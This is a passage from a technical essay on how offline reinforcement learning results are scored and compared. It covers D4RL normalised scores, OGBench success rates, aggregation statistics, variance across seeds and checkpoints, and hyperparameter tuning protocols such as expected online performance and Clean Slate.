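| Flow, merging road | the controller that made the data | ≈118 | ≈330 | ≈21 |
| CARLA, lane | estimated maximum | ≈−1 | ≈1,020 | ≈100 |

All datasets for a given locomotion robot or Adroit task share one pair of reference returns (*Double Check Your State Before Trusting It*, 2022). Each Maze2D dataset has its own pair (*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Reverse Model-based Imagination*, 2021). The locomotion references have not changed since 2020, and *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) still uses the same six returns.

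Many policies beat the reference when it is an agent or a controller. CQL scored 111.0 on walker2d-medium-expert because its policy earned a return of 5,097, compared with 4,592 for the reference SAC agent. AlgaeDICE scored 196.4 on the merging-road task. The reference controller there imitates how people drive, which is not the best way to keep traffic moving, so nearly doubling its lead over random actions is less remarkable than it sounds.

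Cloning can also score above 100, and it reached 125.6 on the expert data for the Adroit hammer task. Cloning copies a strategy without looking for a better one, so this result probably has more to do with where Fu and colleagues set the score of 100 than with how well cloning works.

Even the three locomotion references, all SAC agents, are not equally demanding. The documentation of robomimic, a robot-learning library, reports that IQL trained on D4RL's expert recordings scores 93.3 on HalfCheetah, 110.5 on Hopper and 109.1 on Walker2d. TD3+BC's scores are within two points of those. A score of 95 from expert data would therefore be strong on HalfCheetah but disappointing on Hopper. The documentation also reports that some HalfCheetah results differ from earlier ones, and its maintainers suspect that the newer version of the physics simulator is the cause. The reference returns are fixed,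 so any change in a policy's return caused by a simulator update also changes its normalised score.

The robomimic table gives the raw return next to each score, so readers can check the conversion. It also helps locate the swap in the 2020 CQL results for hopper-medium and walker2d-medium. In the robomimic runs, CQL scores 59.2 on Hopper and 79.7 on Walker2d, close to the normalised 58.0 and 79.2 from 2020, so the swap is more likely in the raw returns. This match is good evidence but not conclusive, because the newer runs use v2 data and different code.

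### What a point is worth

Ten points of normalised score are about 325 units of return in Hopper and 1,240 in HalfCheetah. This difference is intended, because rescaling is meant to stop HalfCheetah's larger returns from dominating an average. But equal gains in points aren't necessarily equally hard to achieve. Going from 40 to 50 may require a slightly better gait on one robot and a solution to a different problem on another.

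Different behaviours can also produce the same score. A Hopper episode lasts at most 1,000 steps and ends early if the robot falls. A score of 50 could come from a robot that hops slowly to the end, or from one that hops fast and falls halfway. In Adroit, the score is an even poorer guide to behaviour. The hammer task rewards partial progress, so a low score doesn't show whether the nail went in.

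A bigger problem is that the reference score is the same whatever data the agent learns from. On halfcheetah-random, CQL scored 35.4 and cloning scored 2.1, so CQL learned to run from recordings that contain hardly any running. That is more impressive than its 62.4 on halfcheetah-medium-expert, where half of the recordings come from an expert.

Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2022), in *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, argue that it can be too optimistic to expect expert performance from an algorithm that learned from weak policies. They instead normalise by the performance of the best policy that collected the training data. An example with invented returns for HalfCheetah shows the effect:

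| | Best recorded policy | Learned policy | D4RL score | Learned return as % of best recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak data | 2,000 | 5,300 | 45 | 265 |
| Strong data | 11,000 | 10,000 | 83 | 91 |

The second result is far better by D4RL's measure. By the other measure, the first algorithm improved greatly on its data, while the second fell short of a policy it only had to copy. A value above 100 on that measure means that the algorithm achieved the aim of offline reinforcement learning.

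This measure also has drawbacks. It requires knowing which policies collected the data and what return they get on the test task. That is easy for a partly trained SAC agent but harder for AntMaze's play data, where the robot was often walking somewhere other than the test goal. Simple division also fails when the best recorded return is negative or close to zero, as it can be on the hammer task, so a random baseline would have to be subtracted first. And scores on halfcheetah-medium and halfcheetah-medium-expert would no longer be in the same units, which makes it harder to see how much the better data helps.

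### Same name, different scale

Normalised scores outside D4RL may use different reference returns. *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same formula on robots of the same names, in a newer version of the environments, with reference returns of 10,574 for HalfCheetah, 3,226 for Hopper and 3,946 for Walker2d. It calls these returns optimal, though D4RL's SAC agents earned more on all three. A HalfCheetah return of 5,232 scores 44.4 with D4RL's references and 50.8 with the 2026 paper's, and a Walker2d return of 3,659 scores 79.7 and 92.7 respectively. Hopper's scores barely change because its two references are nearly equal. In these examples, comparing scores directly between the two papers could show a gain of up to 13 points that comes only from the different references.

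Minari attaches reference scores to individual datasets. According to Farama Foundation's *minari functions*, the lower score is the average return of a random policy, which the software estimates if the dataset's creator doesn't supply it.

Another option is to take the top of the scale from the experiment itself. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues, 2026), which compares online algorithms, sets 0 at the lowest achievable return and 1 at the 95th percentile of the average returns of all runs, pooled over every algorithm in the study. This avoids a weakness of D4RL's locomotion references, because no single method or lucky run sets the scale. But adding an algorithm to the study changes the scale, so these scores can't be compared across papers, whereas D4RL's constants, though arbitrary, are the same for everyone who uses them correctly.

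### Success rates

In AntMaze, the reward is 1 for reaching the goal and the reference scores are 0 and 1, so D4RL's formula only turns the fraction of successful episodes into a percentage. CQL's average return of 0.612 on antmaze-medium-play becomes 61.2. Kim and Oh describe their AntMaze score as the number of goals reached in 100 episodes. OGBench also uses success rate for all its tasks.

A success rate always lies between 0 and 100, and it needs no expert, so nobody has to decide how good the reference should be. Readers can also understand it without seeing other results on the task. HIQL's 65% on antmaze-giant-navigate, for example, means that the ant reached the goal in about two out of three attempts.

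The price is that each episode yields only a yes or a no, and this hides several things.

OGBench's success rate doesn't measure speed, although Park and colleagues define the aim as reaching the goal in as few steps as possible. If episodes can last 1,000 steps, a policy that always arrives after 400 steps and one that always arrives after 900 both have a success rate of 100%. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first policy's discounted return is about 150 times the second's. Speed affects the success rate only when a slow policy runs out of steps. In D4RL's Maze2D, the score depends more on speed because the ball receives a reward of 1 for every step it spends at the goal. A policy that finds a quicker way than the scripted controller can therefore score above 100.

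Near misses count as failures, so an ant that stops just short of the goal gets the same 0 as one that falls over at the start. The mazes check only the robot's position, so a clumsy arrival counts as much as a steady one.

The success rate also doesn't measure partial completion, which matters most in the arm tasks. With four blocks and state inputs, all six of the original OGBench methods scored 0, but a policy that places three blocks correctly gets the same score as one that never picks up a block. In the single-task variants, the training reward counts the unfinished subtasks, so the algorithm gets credit for progress while it learns, but the published result is still a success rate.

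On long tasks, small differences in reliability per step can produce large differences in success rate. If a policy gets each step right 90% of the time, independently of the others, and can't repair a mistake, it finishes a four-step task in 66% of attempts, an eight-step task such as Scene's longest in 43%, and a 24-step task such as the hardest puzzle in 8%. Raising its reliability per step to 95% lifts the last figure to 29%. But a policy that improves from 50% to 70% per step on the 24-step task shows no visible change, since both success rates round to 0%. These figures are only a guide, because real policies can sometimes undo an error, but they explain why a method can improve for a long time before its success rate on a hard task rises noticeably above zero.

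Yes-or-no results are also noisy. If a policy's true success rate is 50%, a test of 100 episodes has a standard error of 5 percentage points, and differences between training runs add to this. Park and colleagues print in bold every result that is at least 95% of the best in its row. If the best score is 96, any score above about 91 is also in bold. On the state-based task with three blocks, the best score is 4, so a score of 3 is not in bold, even though the difference is one success in 100 attempts.

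### Counting subtasks

FrankaKitchen's score is partway between a normalised score and a success rate. It counts finished subtasks, and each of the four is worth 25 points, for a maximum of 100. CQL's 43.8 on kitchen-complete means it finished 1.75 subtasks per episode on average, which appears rounded to 1.8 in the table of raw returns.

Like a success rate, this score has a fixed upper limit and can be calculated without a trained expert. It also gives partial credit, for example when an arm opens the microwave and moves the kettle but never reaches the light switch. It doesn't measure speed, and it gives no credit for a cabinet door left almost open.

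The average also doesn't show whether a policy completes all four subtasks in the same episode. A policy that finishes the same two subtasks in every episode scores 50, as does one that finishes all four in half its episodes and none in the rest. The first would have a success rate of 0%, because it never brings the kitchen to its target state, and the second would have 50%. Readers looking for evidence of stitching need to know which happened. Reporting the share of episodes with all four subtasks done alongside the normalised score would show this and require no extra test episodes.

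## Combining tasks, seeds and checkpoints into one result

A normalised score or a success rate describes one trained policy on one task. To get a headline result for a method, researchers average over test episodes, checkpoints (copies of the policy saved during training), seeds and tasks. They choose a rule for each step, and a different rule can change which method ranks first.

### The D4RL total

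Papers that use D4RL often sum normalised scores across datasets. In *Convex-Hull-Neighborhood Smooth Dual Generalization*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report totals of 1,199.4 on Gym-MuJoCo and 445.8 on AntMaze for their method, CSDG, both the highest among the methods they compare. The Gym-MuJoCo total covers 15 datasets, an average of 80.0, and the AntMaze total covers six, an average of 74.3. Readers need the number of datasets to interpret a total. The same paper also gives CSDG a Gym-MuJoCo total of 875.6, which leaves out the three expert datasets.

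Those three datasets add 323.8 points, over a quarter of the larger total. Behavioural cloning gets 311.5 points on the same three. Easy tasks like these raise every method's total by about the same amount, so they do little to distinguish the methods.

One dataset can also decide a comparison. In AntMaze, CSDG's total is 29.8 points above that of CPI, another recent method, but CPI scores higher on four of the six datasets. CSDG's lead comes from the two large mazes, above all antmaze-large-play, where it scores 56.1 and CPI scores 20.6, a gap of 35.5 points that exceeds the whole lead. In Gym-MuJoCo, one dataset narrows CSDG's lead instead. The closest rival, ANQ, is only 4.9 points behind in total because CSDG scores 8.2 on hopper-random and ANQ scores 31.1. Many papers leave out the random datasets, and without them CSDG's lead would be 16.6 points.

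A dataset with highly variable scores makes the total unreliable. CSDG's score on halfcheetah-random is 33.7 ± 6.8, while the spread on most other Gym-MuJoCo datasets is below 2. If these spreads are standard deviations over the paper's ten seeds, halfcheetah-random contributes about 55% of the variance of CSDG's total. Assuming that ANQ's scores also come from ten seeds, CSDG's 4.9-point lead over ANQ in the total is then about as large as the standard error of that lead, so a new set of runs could easily reverse the order.

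Some columns in such tables probably come from older papers. In the CSDG comparison, BCQ's AntMaze scores include 78.9, 6.7 and 2.2, which exactly match the 2020 D4RL table, although the datasets are labelled v2. A total built from such scores mixes data versions and numbers of seeds.

Park and colleagues averaged OGBench success rates within categories such as locomotion, manipulation and stitching, and did not compute a single total. They left some environments out of every category as too simple or too special. One of these is PointMaze, where QRL does best, so QRL's strongest results do not appear in the summary.

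### Five summaries of one invented table

The scores below are invented. Three methods, A, B and C, each have four runs on three tasks, on D4RL's scale.

| Task | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160, 170, 180, 190 | 72, 74, 76, 78 | 64, 66, 68, 70 |
| 2 | 25, 30, 35, 40 | 68, 70, 72, 74 | 60, 62, 64, 66 |
| 3 | 5, 10, 15, 20 | 0, 0, 0, 4 | 56, 58, 60, 62 |

| Summary | A | B | C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
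| Sum of task averages | 220 | 147 | 189 | A |
| Mean | 73.3 | 49.0 | 63.0 | A |
| Median of task averages | 32.5 | 71.0 | 63.0 | B |
| Interquartile mean (IQM) | 51.7 | 60.0 | 63.0 | C |
| Optimality gap (lower is better) | 51.7 | 51.0 | 37.0 | C |

The *mean* is the sum divided by the number of tasks, so the mean and the sum always rank methods in the same order. A ranks first on both because it scores very high on task 1, although it does badly on the other two tasks.

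The *median* is the middle of the three task averages. It does not depend on how high the best average is or how low the worst one is, so B wins despite failing almost completely on task 3.

To compute the *IQM*, one sorts a method's 12 scores regardless of task, discards the lowest three and the highest three, and averages the remaining six. For B, the remaining scores are 4, 68, 70, 72, 72 and 74. The 4 lowers their average to 60, so the IQM partly reflects the failure on task 3. For A, the score of 160 remains, because task 1 supplies a third of the scores and the IQM removes only the top quarter. An unusual task can therefore still influence the IQM when there are as few tasks as in AntMaze.

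The *optimality gap* is the average shortfall from a target, here 100, where a score above the target counts as a shortfall of zero. A's shortfalls on the three tasks are 0, 67.5 and 87.5, which average 51.7. On OGBench, where no score exceeds 100, the gap is 100 minus the mean, so it adds no information beyond the mean.

A *performance profile* shows the share of a method's runs that score above each threshold, so researchers don't have to choose a single number to summarize the results.

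| Share of runs above | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83% | 67% | 100% |
| 50 | 33% | 67% | 100% |
| 70 | 33% | 50% | 0% |
| 100 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

If one method's curve lies above another's everywhere, that method scores better on any reasonable summary. Here the curves cross, so the best method depends on what the user needs. C is the safest choice, B scores above 70 more often, and only A exceeds the reference score.

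The *probability of improvement* is the chance that a random run of one method beats a random run of another on a randomly chosen task. B beats C in every such comparison on tasks 1 and 2 and in none on task 3, so its probability of improvement over C is 67%. The measure doesn't include the size of the differences, which is why B does better on it while C does better on the mean, the IQM and the optimality gap.

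All these summaries are estimates from a few runs, and a *stratified bootstrap interval* shows how uncertain they are. For each task separately (hence "stratified"), a program draws four scores at random from the method's four, allowing repeats, and then computes the summary from the new table. It does this thousands of times and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. For the mean, the interval is about 69 to 78 for A and about 62 to 64 for C. These intervals do not overlap, so A's higher mean is unlikely to be due to chance variation between runs. But the procedure redraws runs and keeps the tasks fixed, so it cannot show whether A would also lead on a different set of tasks, and A's lead here depends on one task out of three.

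The IQM can hide progress on a benchmark's hardest tasks. If a new method is the first to make any progress on the hardest few, its scores there may still fall in the lowest quarter, which the IQM discards. A performance profile or a table of per-task scores would show the progress.

### What 100 runs per algorithm revealed

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) introduced most of these tools to reinforcement learning. The paper studied Atari 100k, a benchmark on which agents learn 26 Atari games from two to three hours of play each. Most earlier papers on the benchmark had reported three or five runs. Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times on every game, then repeatedly drew small sets of runs from the 100 to see what a paper with fewer runs might have reported.

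The median, the main score usually reported on that benchmark, varied so much that published rankings could be wrong. The algorithm DER may be better than OTR, although OTR had the higher published median. The median was also biased when there were few runs. For the algorithm SPR, the expected median from five runs differed by 0.03 from the expected median from 100 runs, on a scale where an average human scores 1. SPR's lead over a rival was only 0.08.

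They then tested how many runs it takes to detect a known improvement by comparing SPR with a copy of itself whose scores they had raised by a fixed percentage. Detecting a 25% improvement with medians took 25 runs, and a 10% improvement took 100. Even when both sets of scores came from the unmodified algorithm, medians from 100 runs could differ by 20%. The IQM needed far fewer runs, which is the main argument for it.

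"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" found similar problems on other benchmarks. On the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated robot tasks, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they had claimed to beat. On Procgen, a set of 16 video games, many methods published as improvements had only a 50–70% probability of beating the older method. In one case the probability was 40–50%, so the older method was at least as likely to win.

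Agarwal and colleagues released their tools as a software library, rliable, and asked researchers to publish the scores of every run. In their tests, the bootstrap intervals worked well from about ten runs, but intervals from three runs were too narrow. *Three Steps at a Time* (2026), a paper on contrastive reinforcement learning, uses rliable to give 95% intervals for OGBench results from three seeds, so those intervals are probably too narrow.

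None of these experiments used D4RL or OGBench. The statistical argument still applies to them because it concerns small samples, but the number of runs needed depends on how much results vary between runs.

### How much single runs differ

A confidence interval shows how far an estimated average may be from the true one. It shrinks as researchers add runs, even if the runs differ as much as before. Tanaka and Mahmood argue in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that papers often present such intervals as if they measured the differences between runs.

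One study trained two online algorithms, PPO and SAC, 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks. A statistical test found significant departures from a bell curve in about 68% of the resulting score distributions. Many of these were skewed or had two peaks. On the pendulum-swingup task, 30% of the PPO runs failed, and their scores fell more than one standard deviation from the mean. Reporting results as "mean ± standard deviation" can therefore hide a group of failures.

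They propose the min-max IPR-90 as a replacement, which is the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the runs, divided by the distance between the task's lowest and highest scores. In their experiments, normalising the activations inside the network narrowed this range for PPO but hardly changed it for SAC. The measure needs many runs. With the eight seeds common on OGBench, the 5th percentile lies close to the single worst run, so a plot of all eight scores is more useful.

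This variation matters to the user of an offline method, who has to deploy one of the resulting policies, often without a chance to test it first. A method that fails in one run out of four is much worse for that user than one with the same average and steady results. Tanaka and Mahmood consider the variation less important for offline learning because a bad policy does no harm while it trains on recorded data, but this argument covers only training.

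Offline scores can vary widely between seeds. Seno and Imai (2021) used the software library *d3rlpy* to run several offline algorithms with ten seeds each on D4RL's locomotion data. On hopper-medium-expert, AWAC scored 42.7 ± 46.5 and PLAS+P, which restricts the policy to actions like the recorded ones, scored 77.5 ± 50.4. On halfcheetah-medium, by contrast, CQL scored 41.7 ± 0.2. Seno and Imai note that many of the original papers had used three or four seeds.

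On OGBench's image-based 4x4 puzzle, Park and colleagues report 60 ± 5 for GCIVL and 60 ± 41 for HIQL, from four seeds each. Three runs at 80% and one at 0% would produce numbers like HIQL's. The two methods have the same average, but the result of a single training run is much less predictable with HIQL.

### Last checkpoint or best checkpoint

During training, a policy's performance can rise and fall from one test to the next. Researchers use four rules to turn these tests into one score per run:

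- The final policy alone. Seno and Imai use this rule for D4RL.
- The average of the last three tests. Park and colleagues use it for OGBench. *Intention-Conditioned Flow Occupancy Models* (2025) also averages the last three tests and explicitly rejects reporting the best one.
- The average of the last ten tests, as in Yang and colleagues' D4RL results.
- The best test of each run. The Minari scores of Younis and colleagues follow this rule. Seno and Imai used it for their Atari results, in the same paper that used final policies for D4RL.

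Papers also change scoring rules between tables. *Learning Multiple Timescales for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follows OGBench's rule in its main results but scores its ablations (tests that remove one part of the method) on the final checkpoint only. The same method can then have two scores in one paper, so a difference between a main result and an ablation result may come from the scoring rule.

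Agarwal and colleagues measured the effect of taking a maximum on Atari 100k. The algorithm CURL had reported results this way and appeared to beat DER, whose results came from the end of training. When they scored DER by CURL's rule, it scored far higher than CURL's published results. The change of rule had a larger effect than the real difference between the algorithms.

For a success rate, we can calculate how much of the effect is due to luck. Suppose a policy has a 50% chance of succeeding in each episode at every checkpoint.

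| Testing schedule | Average of all tests | Expected best test |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tests of 250 episodes | 50% | about 55% |
| 10 tests of 100 episodes | 50% | about 58% |
| 10 tests of 10 episodes | 50% | about 74% |
| 100 tests of 10 episodes | 50% | about 87% |

The last row matches the schedule that Seno and Imai describe, with a test every 5,000 steps over 500,000 steps, although they did not take the best test score on D4RL. Real ups and downs during training would add to these figures, so taking the best test score inflates results most for the least stable methods. More seeds do not help, because every seed's score is too high. Running the chosen checkpoint again on new episodes would remove the luck, but the checkpoint would still have been chosen using the simulator.

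Averaging the last few tests lowers the score of a method that learns quickly and then deteriorates. This is fair for offline learning, because a user without a simulator would not know when to stop training.

### Test episodes and seeds

Extra test episodes make each run's score more precise, but they do not reduce the differences between training runs.

HIQL's result on antmaze-giant-navigate, 65 ± 5 over eight seeds, shows that differences between trained policies cause more error on OGBench than chance in testing. With 750 episodes per seed, chance in testing accounts for a spread of at most about 1.7 points, so nearly all of the ±5 must come from differences between the policies. Training more policies would make the average more precise, but testing each one for longer would hardly help. With a spread of 5 points, the usual 95% interval for the average is about ±4 points with eight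 seeds and about ±12 points with three.

Park and colleagues allow researchers to use 20 episodes per goal instead of 50 to save computing time, which reduces precision only slightly if the number of seeds stays the same. Some papers reduce the protocol further. *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* (2026) uses five seeds, trains for 200,000 steps instead of a million, and tests each agent three times with 20 episodes per goal, for a total of 300 episodes per agent. It runs all its methods under this protocol, so the comparison within the paper is sound, but its scores are not comparable with the original ones.

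*Planning as Descent* (2025) compares its scores with published OGBench results, although it used less training and fewer test episodes. It calls the comparison conservative because its own method had less of both. For training, that is plausible but not certain, since offline methods can get worse with more steps. Having fewer test episodes doesn't put the method at a disadvantage, because it only makes the score noisier, and the noise can raise or lower it.

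Episode counts can also mislead, because a paper may give the total over all seeds or the number per seed. *World-Model Policy Arbiter for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests each method in 750 episodes per dataset in total across three seeds. In OGBench, Park and colleagues run 750 episodes per dataset for each of eight seeds, or 6,000 in total.

The *Arbiter* paper is stricter in another respect. It tests every method on the same episodes, with the same starting positions and goals, and compares the methods episode by episode. An unusually hard start then lowers every method's score, so its effect largely cancels out of the difference. To get an interval, the paper resamples seeds and then episodes within each seed, so the interval reflects both sources of error. It calls a difference significant only if the interval excludes zero. However, resampling three seeds can produce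 only ten different combinations, so the interval gives only a rough idea of how much new training runs would change the result.

### What bold type marks

Other papers have adopted OGBench's 95% rule for bold type, although the rule doesn't account for noise. For example, HIQL's 60 ± 41 and GCIVL's 60 ± 5 on the image-based puzzle are both in bold.

Bold type and headlines can overstate a lead. *Retimed Bellman Flows* (Xu, Chen and Yan, 2026) describes the results of its method, ReBF, on 38 OGBench and D4RL tasks as state-of-the-art. The paper groups the tasks into seven domains, and ReBF has the highest average score in three of them.

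On the tasks with two blocks, ReBF scores 76 ± 6 and the next-best method, PCBF, scores 70 ± 7. The threshold for bold type is 72.2, so only ReBF's score is in bold. If the ± values are standard deviations over the eight seeds, the 95% interval for the 6-point difference runs from about −1 to 13, which favours ReBF but does not rule out a tie. On the image-based version of the same tasks, ReBF scores 3 and another method, Value Flows, scores 13.

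Averaged over all 38 tasks, ReBF scores 40.8 and Value Flows 39.3. This average mixes two units, because eight of the tasks are D4RL's Adroit tasks, which use normalised scores, and the other 30 are OGBench tasks, which use success rates. ReBF leads Value Flows by 4 points on the Adroit tasks and by 0.8 points on the OGBench tasks.

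## Tuning on the test environment

All the scores above also depend on hyperparameters set before training. An offline reinforcement learning algorithm is not allowed to act in the environment while it learns, but researchers usually choose its hyperparameters by running trained policies in the same simulator that later produces the published score.

The most important setting is often the one that controls how closely the policy follows the data, such as α in FQL. Its best value depends on the dataset, because a policy should stay closer to an expert's recorded actions than to those of an untrained network. The training run gives no reliable sign of the best value, since a high predicted return may only mean that the critic overrates unrecorded actions. Error on held-out data, which researchers use for tuning in supervised learning, measures how well the policy imitates the data rather than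 how much return it earns.

Researchers train a policy with each of several hyperparameter values, run all the policies in the simulator and report the score of the best one. A hospital could not tune this way because it would have to try every policy on patients. The practice also distorts comparisons, since a method tuned over thirty values is more likely to get a high maximum score than an equally good method tuned over three.

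### D4RL's tuning tasks and evaluation tasks

Fu and colleagues foresaw this problem and, in an appendix, divide D4RL's tasks into some for tuning and others for evaluation. Researchers may try any number of settings on the tuning tasks, then keep the chosen settings unchanged and measure the final score on the evaluation tasks. They still need a simulator, but not one of the target task. This is roughly the position of an engineer who can simulate one robot but has only recordings from another.

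Most researchers did not follow the split. In 2022, Kurenkov and Kolesnikov wrote that most comparisons still used online scores for the best settings, and that many papers, including the one that introduced CQL, did not report how many settings were tried. Jackson and colleagues found in 2025 that most earlier research had implicitly selected among trained policies online. They list CQL and ReBRAC among the methods whose developers tuned extensively on the target environment, and ReBRAC's published settings differ across D4RL datasets. *Fast and Highly Expressive Policy Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses task-specific settings for D4RL and a grid search over seven values of one coefficient.

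Nobody appears to have counted how many papers kept to the split, but researchers had an obvious reason to ignore it. If only one researcher followed it, their method would be tuned on other tasks while its rivals were tuned on the target, and it would probably have scored lower. Settings also transfer imperfectly between tasks, so following the split lowers scores even when the algorithm is good.

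### Expected online performance

Kurenkov and Kolesnikov accept that researchers will try some policies online, and ask them to report how the score depends on the number of policies tried, called the online evaluation budget. Their measure, expected online performance, comes from natural language processing, where researchers use it to compare models under different search budgets.

Suppose a researcher draws settings at random and trains a policy with each. Let F(v) be the probability that a policy produced this way has a return of at most v. A user who can try b policies keeps the best of them. The best return is at most v only if all b returns are, and because the draws are independent, this has probability F(v)^b. Expected online performance is the average of the best return under that distribution:

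E(b) = ∫ v dF(v)^b.

Nobody knows F exactly, but an ordinary hyperparameter search supplies an estimate. If the search produced N policies with returns V₁ ≤ V₂ ≤ … ≤ V_N, the estimate of F at V_i is i/N, and the integral becomes a weighted sum:

E(b) = Σ V_i · [(i/N)^b − ((i − 1)/N)^b].

The formula printed in the paper has an extra factor of 1/N. This must be a mistake, since the weights in square brackets already add up to 1.

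If three policies have returns of 1,390, 1,813 and 2,179, then for b = 1 each has a weight of 1/3, and the result is the plain average, 1,794. For b = 2, the weights are 1/9, 3/9 and 5/9, and the result is 1,969. As b grows, the result approaches 2,179. A researcher who has run a search can therefore draw the whole curve without training more policies.

The formula allows the same policy to be drawn twice. The published table seems to assume that every trial uses a new policy, because its scores reach the best run's score when the budget equals the number of policies. Under that rule, the three returns above give 2,057 for two trials and 2,179 for three, matching the table's row for behavioural cloning. The two rules give nearly the same result when N is much larger than b.

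### Hopper with one trial and with thirty

The table shows returns on Hopper, but the data come from NeoRL, another collection of offline datasets, so the figures are not comparable with D4RL scores. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov calculated the returns from hyperparameter search results that NeoRL's developers had released. The last column shows how many settings the developers tried for each method.

| Method | 1 trial | 2 trials | 3 trials | 4 trials | 8 trials | All trials | Settings tried |
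|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 1,794 | 2,057 | 2,179 | – | – | 2,179 | 3 |
| CQL | 1,773 | 1,954 | 2,072 | 2,161 | 2,391 | 2,832 | 30 |
| PLAS | 1,475 | 1,833 | 1,996 | 2,096 | 2,316 | 2,507 | 15 |
| BCQ | 1,325 | 1,605 | 1,742 | 1,826 | 1,986 | 2,062 | 12 |
| CRR | 1,013 | 1,339 | 1,477 | 1,545 | 1,636 | 1,668 | 12 |
| BREMEN | 883 | 1,148 | 1,318 | 1,439 | 1,691 | 1,795 | 12 |

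A conventional paper would report only the "All trials" column, where CQL beats cloning by 30%. With one trial, the gap between them is 21 in about 1,800, which is too small to be meaningful. With two or three trials, cloning is about 100 ahead, and CQL needs more than four trials to beat cloning's best result. The order of CRR and BREMEN also reverses between four and eight trials.

The last column further weakens the conventional comparison. NeoRL tried ten times as many settings for CQL as for cloning, so CQL's final lead comes partly from a longer search. Cloning wins when each method gets three trials, the most for which the data allow an equal comparison. Whether cloning would have kept up with CQL over thirty trials is unknown.

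The same thing happened on other robots. On Walker2d, CQL did better than PLAS only up to a budget of nine or ten policies. In one comparison, BCQ looked best until its search ended, and PLAS overtook it only because PLAS's search was longer.

Kurenkov and Kolesnikov then ran cloning, CQL and TD3+BC themselves with equal search budgets on three tasks outside robotics: managing energy use in buildings, trading shares and controlling a simulated industrial plant. Cloning was again competitive at small budgets, but they do not claim that it is the better algorithm when trials are plentiful.

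Their measure assumes that one trial shows how good a policy is. In their experiments, though, they averaged each policy's return over 100 episodes and three seeds. A factory that runs a new controller only once gets a much less reliable estimate.

### The Clean Slate protocol

Jackson and colleagues therefore count the budget in single episodes. Their protocol starts from the observation that researchers use "offline reinforcement learning" for four different problems:

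- *Zero-shot*: the researcher trains one policy and deploys it unchanged.
- *Selection before deployment*: the researcher trains several policies, tests them in a limited number of episodes and deploys the best.
- *Selection after deployment*: the researcher trains several policies, deploys one and switches between them according to how they perform in use.
- *Offline-to-online*: the researcher trains one policy and continues to train it on new data after deployment.

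By their account, many published scores come from methods selected by testing in the environment before deployment, although the papers describe the problem as if no one had interacted with the environment. Those papers set no limit on the number of test episodes and usually don't report how many they used.

They also define a method as an algorithm together with a fixed range for each hyperparameter, which must be the same for all datasets. Otherwise a paper can use a different narrow range for each dataset and in effect propose a new method each time.

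The protocol works as follows:

1. Draw settings at random from the method's range and train a policy with each. The experiments use 20 policies per dataset.
2. Run every policy for many episodes and store all the returns. No further simulation is necessary.
3. Pick 8 of the 20 policies at random and let a selection algorithm choose between them. Each time it tries a policy, it sees the return of one stored episode.
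4. After each try, note which policy the selection algorithm currently rates highest, and record that policy's true average return.
5. Repeat the selection 500 times and average the results.

The selection algorithm is a bandit, a method for choosing repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. It follows the upper confidence bound rule, which adds a bonus to each policy's average return so far and tries the policy with the highest total. The bonus shrinks the more often the bandit has tried a policy, so policies it has tried less often get another chance before it settles on one.

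The result is a curve of the chosen policy's true score against the number of episodes used. It starts at about the score of a randomly chosen setting and approaches the score that papers normally report as the number of episodes grows.

### Distractor policies

On some datasets the curve unexpectedly dips before it rises. Jackson and colleagues traced one such dip to a group of ReBRAC policies trained on hopper-medium, which they call distractor policies. These had lower average returns than the best policies, but their best episodes had higher returns than any episode from the best policies.

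An invented example shows why such policies cause a dip. Suppose that five of eight policies return 100 in every episode. The other three, the distractors, return 105 in half of their episodes and 40 in the rest, for an average of 72.5. After one episode, the bandit has tried only one policy, which has a 37.5% chance of being a distractor, so the expected true average of the chosen policy is 89.7. After eight episodes, the bandit has tried each policy once, and it picks a distractor if at least one of the three had a good episode. This happens 87.5% of the time, which lowers the expected true average to 75.9. The bandit can correct the mistake only by trying the same policy repeatedly.

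A Hopper policy that moves fast and sometimes falls would behave like this. The dip grew when the bandit had more policies to choose from, so a user with few test episodes should compare few policies. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov's measure cannot show this effect, because it always identifies the best policy tried.

### ReBRAC and IQL under the protocol

Jackson and colleagues tested ten algorithms on the nine D4RL datasets they recommend. ReBRAC had the top score for at least one number of episodes on five of the nine, and IQL did on four. Each did worse than other baselines on some of the remaining datasets, and no algorithm did well on all nine. Methods that learn a model of the environment did badly outside locomotion.

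Leading "at some number of episodes" is an easy criterion to meet, since several methods can lead on the same dataset at different numbers of episodes. The result supports using ReBRAC and IQL as the baselines that a new method should have to beat, as Jackson and colleagues do, but it doesn't rank one above the other.

They also built a hybrid, TD3-AWR, which replaces ReBRAC's cloning term with IQL's weighted cloning. It scored higher than ReBRAC at every budget on six of the nine datasets and lower at every budget on one. It beat IQL at every budget on seven. On halfcheetah-medium-expert and pen-expert, it beat ReBRAC even with few test episodes, although its settings came from a wider range, which normally makes it less likely that a good one is found early.

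Earlier tuning on D4RL can still affect the protocol's results. The protocol takes each method's hyperparameter range from the paper that introduced the method, and the developers usually chose that range after seeing D4RL scores. A narrow range around values that work on D4RL raises the left end of the curve. IQL's expectile, for example, varies only between 0.5 and 0.9, while the number of critics in SAC-N varies from 5 to 200. The 500 repetitions also draw on the same 20 trained policies, so the confidence intervals do not measure how much the curve would change with 20 new ones.

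### OGBench's default tasks

For each dataset in OGBench's single-task variants, Park and colleagues tuned every method on the default task and reused the settings on the other four. Later papers adopted this rule. *Flow Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it to the same 55 tasks and extends it to images. For example, a policy that moves a single block from camera input gets the settings that worked best for the version with exact coordinates.

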